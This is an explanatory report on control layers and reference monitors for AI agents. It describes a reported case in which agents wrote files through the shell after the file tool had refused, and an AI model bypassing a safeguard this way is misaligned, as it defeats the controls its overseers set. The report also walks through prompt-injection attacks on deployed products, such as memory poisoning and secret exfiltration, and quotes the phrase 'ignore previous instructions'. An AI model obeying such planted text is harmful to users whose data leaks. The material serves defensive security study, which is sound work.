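# Control layers for AI agents: sending every request through one point that enforces policy

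## The reference monitor, and how enforced measures differ from advisory ones

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending email, making payments and messaging other agents. A control layer is a component outside the model that every request for such an action must pass through. It allows, changes or refuses each request according to a policy, an explicit set of rules about which actions and flows of information are acceptable. The layer governs what the agent is permitted to do, not what its model is capable of, so a very capable model can run with very few permissions.

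The reference monitor is about fifty years older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel it consulted assumed that some of them would write hostile programs. The panel proposed putting one small mechanism between every program and everything the program might access. Operating systems later gained many protections of this kind, but agents arrived with few of them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms. It found close counterparts for 11 and none for 65, most of which were protections. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and design analysis, though the team tested 25 of the mechanisms on running products.

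### One task, four kinds of request

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice, check the amount against the contract and email the result to the finance department. The agent sends this request to the model with a list of available tools. The model makes a plan and responds with a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function, which here is a file search. The agent runs the search and adds the text of the invoice to the model's input. Because the contract is ninety pages long, the model then has a second agent read it and report the agreed price. The model compares that price with the invoice amount and makes a final tool call to send the email.

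The user's request started the task, and the model then made its own requests through the tool calls and the call for help. The file search should have returned only data, but an invoice is text and can contain a request, such as a line telling the reader to forward the whole folder to an outside address. If the model wrongly follows that line as an instruction, the result is a prompt injection, the cause of many real attacks on agents. The second agent's report can also contain such requests, and the first agent sees little of where they came from. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, for example, a helper agent works in a separate context and returns only its final message and some metadata, according to the company's *Steering Claude Code* (2026).

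These sources are mixed together in the model's input. Li and colleagues had a helper agent write a false sender line into its own report. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI neutralised the forged line, but OpenAI's Codex CLI left it indistinguishable from a genuine one. A control layer outside the model can treat the sources differently because each arrives over its own channel.

### The path of one request

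The email at the end of the task shows how a generic control layer handles a request. The agent hands the tool call to the layer before anything leaves the machine. The layer then establishes which agent is asking and on whose behalf. It must use something the agent cannot fake, such as a cryptographic credential, because a name in the text of a message does not prove identity.

Next the layer puts the request into a standard form. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for such a layer, gives three versions of one email call. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third adds a stray space and an empty field. Faramesh reduces all three to the same bytes and the same hash, a short fingerprint of those bytes, so a rule has to match only one form. This is easy for an email with four fields but much harder for a shell command, because a shell offers endless ways to write the same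 deletion.

The decision point is the part of the layer that judges the request. In Fatmi's example, it bases its judgement on the class of action (sending email), the version of the policy in force and a fingerprint of the system's current state. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, argue that the layer should judge the final action with every detail filled in, including the recipient and amount. An earlier plan may look harmless, but its details can change or the evidence behind its approval can expire before the agent acts.

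The enforcement point then carries out the verdict by sending the email, changing it (by removing an attachment, say), refusing it, or holding it until a person or a later check decides. Fatmi's example ends in a hold. The program that actually sends email accepts only a signed permit tied to the fingerprint of that one request, so an agent that skips the decision point has no permit and can't send the email. Wu and colleagues caution that, in any design of this kind, a correct verdict does not show that every route to the mail server runs through the enforcement point. That depends on how the particular system is set up.

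Last, the layer writes a record containing the request's fingerprint, the policy version, the state, the verdict, the time, and a hash of the previous record. Altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. An investigator can also rerun the same request, and Fatmi shows that the layer refuses the held email under a stricter policy.

All this adds little delay compared with the seconds a model may take to reply. On a single Apple M1 machine, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took less than 9.61. Fatmi's figures on bypassing are harder to interpret. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit, yet the measured share of executions with a valid permit was 0.9993. Fatmi attributes the rest to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced, but the share should be exactly 1 for a mechanism that is meant to be impossible to bypass.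 The tests also used an executor built to require permits, so they don't show what happens with tools that don't require one.

### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of the Air Force panel and calls the panel's proposed mechanism a reference monitor. A reference is any attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device. The monitor checks each attempt against a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every object. Each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on that object.

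Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a hostile program that can alter the check can defeat it. It must also run on every reference. Anderson reasoned that any programs that have to bypass the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

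That last requirement came from experience. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would leave a system's security unknown, because failing to find a flaw doesn't show that none remain. The same is true of testing an agent by attacking it.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines, did not meet the requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor to read or write a file, and most of the supervisor ran without that confinement, so the hardware did not check every reference. Even if the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. It was also not tamperproof, since several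 teams had already broken in.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a policy to hold. In GCOS III it included most of the operating system. In an agent whose only protection is a written instruction to the model, it includes the model, and nobody can analyse a large neural network completely. Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to current defences and found that rules in the prompt fail all three. The model may not follow such rules, and injected text can override them because it reaches the model in the same input. Their effect also depends on a network that is hard to inspect. Defences outside the model did better, but Li and colleagues rated verifiability as only partial for those that relied on a second model's judgement.

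Anderson stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the hardware works, and someone has secured the building and the communication lines. A reference monitor therefore does not stop a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

### Four principles from 1975

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The paper listed eight design principles, four of which apply directly to control layers for agents.

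Complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered the main underpinning of a protection system, means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing an earlier decision, because permissions may have changed since. An agent can break this principle with an ordinary shell command. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. The University of Vermont similarly warns Claude Code users that built-in file tools and shell commands can reach the same files,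 and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

Least privilege means that every program runs with only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read two folders and write to one address, so if an injection takes it over, the damage is limited to those folders and that address. One way to grant such narrow permissions is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names. Current coding agents fall short of least privilege with their helpers. In 45 of 45 runs by Li and colleagues, a helper agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, even though a helper usually has the smaller job.

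Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because people have to read the code line by line to find flaws that open unwanted paths. Users run into ordinary bugs and report them, but these flaws don't show up in normal use, since normal users don't try forbidden things.

Under the remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, designers start from no access and list what is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that forgetting to list a permission causes a refusal, which a user soon complains about, whereas forgetting to list a prohibition allows access that may go unnoticed for years.

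This old vocabulary fits the new systems closely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every credible action-level defence as a reference monitor at the tool boundary, and uses Anderson's requirements to describe how such defences fail. For example, a side channel means that mediation is incomplete, and a policy written by a language model is harder to verify.

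### When the layer itself fails

A control layer is software, so it will sometimes crash, time out or lose its connection to the policy. The layer fails open if requests then go through unchecked, and fails closed if no requests go through.

Claude Code lets users install hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. These hooks can fail open. According to Anthropic's July 2025 documentation, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the call, while any other error code shows the user a message and lets execution continue. Programs that crash usually exit with code 1, so a typo in a security hook could let through the command it was meant to block, and the user would see only an error message. Recent versions let whoever configures a hook choose to have a failure block the action.

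Other parts of the same products fail closed. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a second model to review risky actions, and Li and colleagues fed both reviewers' programs five kinds of broken reply: a malformed one, an empty one, a server error, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both programs blocked the action in all ten cases, after one to three minutes of retries. However, when a layer that carries all traffic fails closed, all work stops, and an attacker who cannot get a request approved may still be able to halt the agent. Failing open is sensible for a hook that formats code, but hard to defend for one that guards payments.

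### A test for advisory and enforced measures

A safety measure for an agent is enforced if the forbidden action fails even when the model tries its hardest to perform it. Otherwise the measure is advisory, and works only while the model, or another party free to ignore it, complies. This test covers the worst case without assuming that models are malicious. A model may also attempt a forbidden action because of a prompt injection, a rule lost in a long session or a simple misreading.

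Li and colleagues tested this. In some runs, they replaced the model with a script that issued the forbidden tool calls directly, so that only the surrounding program could stop them. One call used the shell to contact an internal machine on the network, and it succeeded in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With a real model, the agent reached the machine in all five runs in Codex CLI and in one of five in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, the model never tried in any of its five runs. Anyone who had watched only the Claude Code runs with a real model might have wrongly concluded that something was protecting the machine.

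A rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation, is advisory by this test. So is a rule in CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Anthropic tells users that for things that must never happen "an instruction is the wrong tool", since the model follows it most of the time but can fail under pressure, in an ambiguous situation or because of an injection. A hook enforces the same rule. When the model asks to delete a folder and everything in it, the hook's script finds the dangerous option in the command and returns a refusal. Claude Code then blocks the call, whether or not the model agrees, and shows the model the reason.

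Safety training is also advisory, however good it is. It changes how often a model attempts something harmful, which may be more useful day to day than many rules, but it cannot stop an attempt once the model makes one. A classifier that only warns cannot stop one either. An email, for example, will already have been sent by the time someone reads the alert. Fatmi notes that logs in general help people reconstruct an action but do not prevent it.

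A classifier binds the agent if it can block commands. Claude Code's auto mode sends commands to a separate model, and any command that model rejects does not run. An approval prompt also binds the agent, provided the program waits for the user's response, because the agent cannot answer the prompt itself.

The strongest enforced measure is to never give the agent the permission. An agent without credentials for the payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever it writes. Claude Code has a weaker version of this. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a narrower rule leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls. The program enforces both kinds of rule. But removing a tool achieves little if the agent has another, uncontrolled way to do the same thing, such as editing files through the shell when the file editor is gone.

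The test also shows that some measures are weaker than they look. Claude Code users can install a hook that keeps the agent from ending its turn until, for instance, all software tests pass. Anthropic says that after eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. This is a reasonable guard against endless loops, but it also means that a model that keeps trying to stop will eventually succeed.

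### Whether a verdict binds, and whether it is right

Whether an agent can ignore a verdict is a separate question from whether the verdict can be wrong, but people often confuse the two. Critics dismiss a blocking classifier as "just another model", even though the agent can't override its refusals. Others trust a rule engine because its refusals are binding, although someone may have written a bad rule. For example, an engine that permits email to any address inside the company will always let an agent send the payroll to the wrong colleague.

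| Measure | Can the model ignore the verdict? | How the verdict goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Yes | The model misreads the rule or follows text that contradicts it |
| Safety training | Yes | The situation differs from those in training |
| Classifier that warns | Yes | It misses attacks and raises false alarms |
| Classifier that blocks | No | The same errors, and the agent writes part of what the classifier reads |
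| Approval prompt | No | A tired person approves without reading |
| Permission never given | No | Whoever set up the agent withheld too little or too much |

The last column shows why an enforced measure can still fall short. Anthropic concedes in its documentation that after the tenth approval, users are no longer reviewing and are "just clicking through". A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions therefore separates what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval, and relies on the operating system to limit access regardless of what the user approves.

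A model trying its hardest to get past a blocking classifier can also word its request so that the classifier takes it for harmless. Both reviewing models that Li and colleagues examined read the text of the action they judge, and the one in Codex CLI also reads the agent's own justification. The team did not try to fool either of them, so how easily that works remains open. Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The one mistaken refusal described an action on a harmless test file as irreversible destruction. The refusal message also told the agent that it might try another tool, which is a problem in a system where the agent can use the shell to get around limits on the file tool.

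Better judges will not remove the problem entirely. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only approximate the data's origin, and it has no advance statement of the user's intent. *Kairos* (2026) argues for holding some actions, because a monitor that can only allow or refuse must err towards either refusing legitimate work or allowing attacks.

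### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

Even an enforcement mechanism that makes perfect decisions and cannot be bypassed has limits. Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out these limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for mechanisms that watch a program's steps one by one and halt it when the next step would break the policy, such as reference monitors and firewalls. Their decisions can depend only on the steps so far, not on the program's future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances.

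Three conditions follow. Write P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable", where a run is a sequence of steps.

- The policy must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a beginning τ is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too: when P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every σ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot wait for a later step to put things right.
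- Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

In computer science, policies that meet all three are called safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Schneider proved that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties.

His standard example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. In the first, "no file read yet", it allows every step, and a file read moves it to the second. The second state has no permitted transition for a send, so the monitor allows every other step but halts the program if it tries to send.

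This rule is useless for the invoice agent, which has to read a file and then send an email. The office wants to keep confidential information in the files from reaching outsiders. That is a rule about information flow, and no monitor of this class can enforce it exactly. Whether an email reveals something about a file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had contained something else, and therefore on runs that never took place. Schneider observed that mechanisms meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, which blocks the leaks along with some harmless behaviour. Every designer of a control layer has to decide how much harmless behaviour to block.

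A monitor also cannot enforce promises about the future. It can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because delivery could always still happen later. Some safety properties are unenforceable for a practical reason. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits longer than ten seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. Monitors that can insert or suppress steps, as well as halt the program, can enforce somewhat more.

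Schneider also showed that two monitors in a row enforce both policies, so an organisation can build a complicated policy out of simple ones and check each separately. Enforcement assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step. The rule against sending after reading holds only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may be hidden deep in the system. For an agent with a shell, the ways of sending include every program on the machine that can open a network connection.

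## Eleven attacks on deployed agents, and which protections were missing

Security researchers have already found hidden ways of sending data in commercial agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code, and examines which long-established security principle the product broke in each case. It is a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and two security organisations.

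### A model that nobody has to trust

The paper treats the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as a component that might do anything. It assumes that attackers can plant text in web pages, documents, code repositories or tool results that the agent will read. It also assumes that they cannot see inside the model and have not already broken into the trusted computing base, which here includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, but not most tools. Only an authorised user, an administrator or a developer can set the policy, and nothing the agent reads may expand what the policy allows.

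The control layer must refuse a forbidden action whatever the model's reason for requesting it, even if the model is pursuing a goal its developers never intended. It must also withstand attacks by the model itself. A forbidden action that the layer blocks in time does not count as a violation.

Least privilege, tamper resistance and complete mediation come directly from 1970s literature. The paper adds secure information flow, which requires that sensitive data never reach a place the policy does not allow, even through a series of individually permitted steps or a side channel. It also adds the "human weak link" principle, under which designers should expect users to approve things they don't understand, administrators to write loose policies and developers to leave bugs in the monitor.

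### Two leaks

ChatGPT's Memories feature stores information about a user and draws on it in later conversations. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, showed that a malicious web page or document could plant an instruction in this stored information. His post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how the instruction made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed and every response, including those in future chats, to the attacker's server, hidden in web requests. OpenAI has since fixed the app.

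Nothing stopped outside text from changing stored data that the app treated as the user's own preferences. There was also no limit on which servers the app could contact, and nothing kept private conversations from being sent to them.

In the Claude Code leak, which Rehberger published in August 2025, an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to call online services, and send them out inside a lookup of an internet address. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its list of pre-approved commands mistakenly included a network-testing command that could carry data out. The check followed this faulty list and let the command run without approval. Schneider warned about this kind of failure, in which a policy on sending data misses one of the ways to send it.

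### Reading the table of attacks

The paper's table marks secure information flow as broken in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. The table below omits secure information flow because it would appear in every row.

| Product or attack | What the attacker could obtain | Other principles broken, by the paper's table |
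|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | The agent's entire file system | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | All later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Control of commands on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | A login token, and with it the account | Complete mediation |
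| Terminal DiLLMa (command-line tools) | Clipboard access and leaked data | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| Devin (secrets) | Passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Code secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | API keys | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix (computer-use agents) | Control of commands on the agent's machine | Least privilege, human weak link |

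The paper's case descriptions don't quite match its table. They also list least privilege as missing in the ChatGPT memory case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance as missing in the Cursor case. Including these would raise the counts to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance, so the lower counts are best read as minimums.

All eleven attacks broke the information-flow principle, but the paper defines that principle broadly. It covers untrusted instructions coming in as well as secrets going out, so almost any prompt injection breaks it. The sample also partly reflects what one skilled researcher looked for, since Rehberger disclosed ten of the eleven attacks and Embrace The Red is among the paper's affiliations. A stricter count of only the attacks that exposed private data would still include nine. The other two, on Amp and on computer-use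 agents, let the attacker run commands.

A gate that judges each request alone would have missed much of this activity. In the Claude Code case, reading a settings file and testing a network connection are both normal work for a coding agent. The harm came when the second request sent out what the first had returned. The attack on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, consisted of opening pages, clicking, copying and pasting, which is what people use a browsing agent for.

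Such a gate can prevent these leaks only by refusing one of the steps every time. The paper suggests roughly this for Devin, a coding agent that leaked secrets in a similar way. It proposes denying access to files containing secrets unless the task requires them, and stopping the agent's tools from contacting arbitrary servers. These rules would probably have prevented the leak, but they also block legitimate jobs that need an unfamiliar server. Layers that track where data came from, such as CaMeL and FORGE, are designed to refuse less.

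Four of the attacks (Copilot, ChatGPT memory, DeepSeek and terminal) also did their damage through the display of the model's answer, which a gate on tool calls would not check. The program showing the answer fetched an image, presented a link for the user to click, ran a script or executed hidden control codes. A control layer for these products has to treat displaying an answer as an action.

Least privilege would have limited the damage in at least six cases, but it is hard to apply to agents. A developer can choose an Android app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, whereas an agent's job changes with every request, and sometimes halfway through one. Devin, for example, had a tool for making a test server visible on the internet, and the attacker used it to publish the agent's files. The paper proposes limiting the tool to a safe range of ports (numbered network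 connections) that only someone outside the sandbox can change, but concedes that the safe range may depend on the task.

The paper did not test its proposed defences against the eleven attacks. Its argument that the principles could have prevented them is an expert judgement made in hindsight. For several attacks, it says a strong defence is still an open research problem.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

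All eleven attacks relied on a model that could mistake somebody else's text for an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats data as a command.

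In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that language models have no such separation between instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks it to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text are part of the same input. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to respect the marks, but the underlying technology still doesn't make that distinction. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

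Telling a model to ignore every instruction it finds in data would also make it much less useful. Agents learn how to call an unfamiliar service by reading its documentation, and they follow the descriptions that come with their tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to the way a web browser constantly loads new code. The browser usually has a record of which address a script came from and can limit what the script does, whereas an agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no firm way to restrict it.

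Even perfect separation would not prevent all harm, because false data can be harmful without containing any instructions. If a forged invoice shows the wrong bank account, the invoice agent may pass that number on to the finance department.

Filters that search for known attack phrases do no better. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

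### What people can catch

Approval prompts constrain the agent, but how much they protect depends on the person who answers them. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had turned off approval for the tool that read the malicious ticket, or had switched on a mode that runs most actions without asking. The Copilot leak required the user to click a harmless-looking link. The paper's table marks a human weak link in two other attacks but not in these, so it probably understates how much the eleven attacks relied on people.

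For the Operator attack, the paper rejects asking the user to confirm every page the agent opens, because users may lack the expertise and patience to judge each one.

People who check an agent's work afterwards may also miss an attack, because the agent's final answer can hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, also keep its final answer from revealing this. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

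The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants had more help than attackers normally get, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. The rates are therefore closer to an upper limit for a single exchange than to an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

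### How far learned defences have come

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found rates near zero.

Models have become considerably better at resisting prompt injection since then. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, attackers with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 reached a success rate of 57.1 per cent when the agent operated a graphical desktop with safeguards on. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 2 of 14 desktop scenarios. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

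Failure rates depend heavily on the type of attack, however. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on 3.77 per cent of attacks in which the instructions were hidden in material the agent read through a tool, a kind that agents constantly face when they read email and web pages.

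The strength of the attacker matters even more. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, and the chance of success within 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker for coding tasks and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the first version succeeded at least once in 31 of them, and a stronger version did so in 38.

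| Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, against the stronger attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without injection probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| With injection probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The probes in the table are classifiers that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. They cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but hardly changed the number of scenarios a persistent attacker could break. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The test also left out the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode, so the full product may do better.

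In the stronger test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, had sent about 64 per cent of the requests to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is good evidence for the newer model, but users get the whole product, in which one safeguard had weakened another. By contrast, some attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 itself, and the attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without probes.

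### The case for relying on robust models

These results also support a serious argument against building elaborate control layers. If each generation of models resists injection better, a company could wait, or use a good model with a classifier and accept a small remaining risk. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quotes, called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". With auto mode on, Fable 5.1 also had no failures in 110 browser scenarios. The attacks in those 110 scenarios were first developed against an older model, though, so the result is weaker evidence of how Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

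Robust models also require less effort from their users. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that controls outside the model take engineering work, can slow the agent down and may block useful tasks. A robust model's protection applies to every tool, without anyone having to write rules for each one.

The better argument is that the meaning of a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context. Emailing a salary figure to the payroll office is routine, but emailing it to a customer is a breach. A model can often distinguish the two cases, while formal policy languages have no general way to express the difference. The paper also acknowledges this limitation. Existing systems that translate such rules into formal policies typically rely on a language model, and nobody can yet guarantee that the translation is correct.

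The paper responds that a model should not decide alone whether an action may go ahead. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model may misread what the user has authorised. Its behaviour can vary between runs, and even a deterministic model can fail when an attacker changes the input slightly. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can develop a separate trick for each model and combine them. A reference monitor checks each action against a written policy, regardless of how the model came to request it.

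Explicit rules also have the advantage that removing a permission leaves every earlier prohibition in place, provided enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning. The hacking classifier that sent Fable's requests to a weaker model shows that changing a learned defence doesn't guarantee this.

Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1 per cent of single attempts in the fixed benchmark, so a thousand similar attempts would produce about one successful attack on average. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

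The paper proposes combining robust models with independent mechanisms. The models would handle meaning and planning, while the mechanisms would limit what the models can carry out. The paper says robust models should also reduce the load on those mechanisms. This answers the claim that robustness is enough, but it leaves the problem of context largely unsolved.

### What governments advise

Official bodies have moved towards the same division of labour, though much of their work is at an early stage. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents (NIST, 2026). The request also covered models that cause harm without an attacker, by gaming their instructions or pursuing the wrong goals. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies. Around the start of May, the US cybersecurity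 agency CISA and its international partners issued guidance on adopting agents, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA and International Partners Release Guidance on Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

In the NCSC post, David C describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model. Designers should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use every tool the model has. The post therefore emphasises limiting the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning ones that don't rely on a language model. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries, and distrusting any product that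 promises to stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

David C also repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers could then do only what the organisation would let a stranger do. The rule would have blocked most of the eleven attacks, but it is severe, because the invoice agent would lose access to the confidential contract as soon as it opened the supplier's invoice and so could not compare the two.

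## Ethane: one controller for a whole network, and the same design for agents

Limiting each agent's permissions becomes difficult when an organisation has hundreds of agents. Universities and companies had the same problem earlier with the computers on their internal networks. Laptops joined and left, some carried viruses, and administrators could not rely on any of them to follow the rules. Two designs from Stanford University, SANE and Ethane, put all the access rules for such a network in one place. Two 2026 designs for agents build directly on them.

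### Rules scattered over many devices

In a typical company network in 2006, firewalls filtered traffic, routers held their own lists of permitted connections, and virtual networks separated groups of machines that shared the same cables. Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues pointed out in *SANE* that each device held a fragment of the policy, which made it difficult to implement one policy correctly for the whole organisation. The rules also referred to addresses and physical ports instead of people, so moving a machine could break them.

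The usual simplifications had problems. An organisation could put every rule in one firewall at the edge of its network, but an attacker who got past it could reach everything inside. It could instead run a firewall on each computer, but whoever took over a computer could switch its firewall off, just as someone who takes over an agent can make it ignore a safety rule in its prompt.

In SANE, a machine could at first contact only a central controller, and had to ask it for permission to reach anything else. If the policy allowed the connection, the controller returned a capability, an encrypted route that the machine attached to every packet. Each switch checked the capability and could decrypt only the part that told it where to send the packet next. Capabilities expired after a few minutes, and the controller could revoke them sooner.

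The team ran SANE on seven workstations for a month. SANE's main drawback was that an organisation had to replace its entire network infrastructure at once.

### What happens to a first packet

*Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) kept the central policy but removed this obstacle. Administrators could add Ethane switches one at a time without changing the computers on the network.

An administrator first registers every switch, machine and user with the controller. When a student connects a laptop, the nearest switch has no instructions for it and forwards its packets to the controller. The controller checks the laptop's hardware address, gives it a network address and records which switch port it is using. Once the student logs in through a web page, the controller can link each packet to a person, a machine and a place.

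Suppose the student now opens a page on a departmental web server. The first packet matches nothing in the switch's table, so the switch sends it to the controller, which checks the policy. A typical rule lets the user "bob" reach the host "websrv" using the web protocol HTTP. The controller can allow the connection, refuse it or require it to pass through a checkpoint, such as a proxy that inspects web traffic. If it allows the connection, it picks a route and adds an entry to the table of every switch along the way. The rest of the connection's packets, together called a flow, follow these entries without going to the controller. An entry lasts until the flow stops carrying packets or the controller revokes it.

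The policy for Stanford's computer science department took 132 lines. Casado and colleagues derived a sample policy from it, and its last rule allows any flow that no earlier rule covers. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. A controller can therefore check every new connection and still permit most of them.

Ethane also could not tell users' traffic apart when several were logged in to one machine, and it applied the least restrictive of their rules. A control layer has the same problem when agents share one credential.

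### Four months at Stanford

The department's controller was a single desktop PC with 512 megabytes of memory. Over four months it managed 19 switches and more than 300 machines, about 120 of which were active in any five-minute period. The machines generated 30 to 40 requests for new flows per second, with a peak of 750. In load tests, the controller set up each flow in less than 1.5 milliseconds at rates of up to 11,000 per second. A much larger Stanford network peaked at under 9,000 requests per second, so one ordinary PC could probably have handled that network too.

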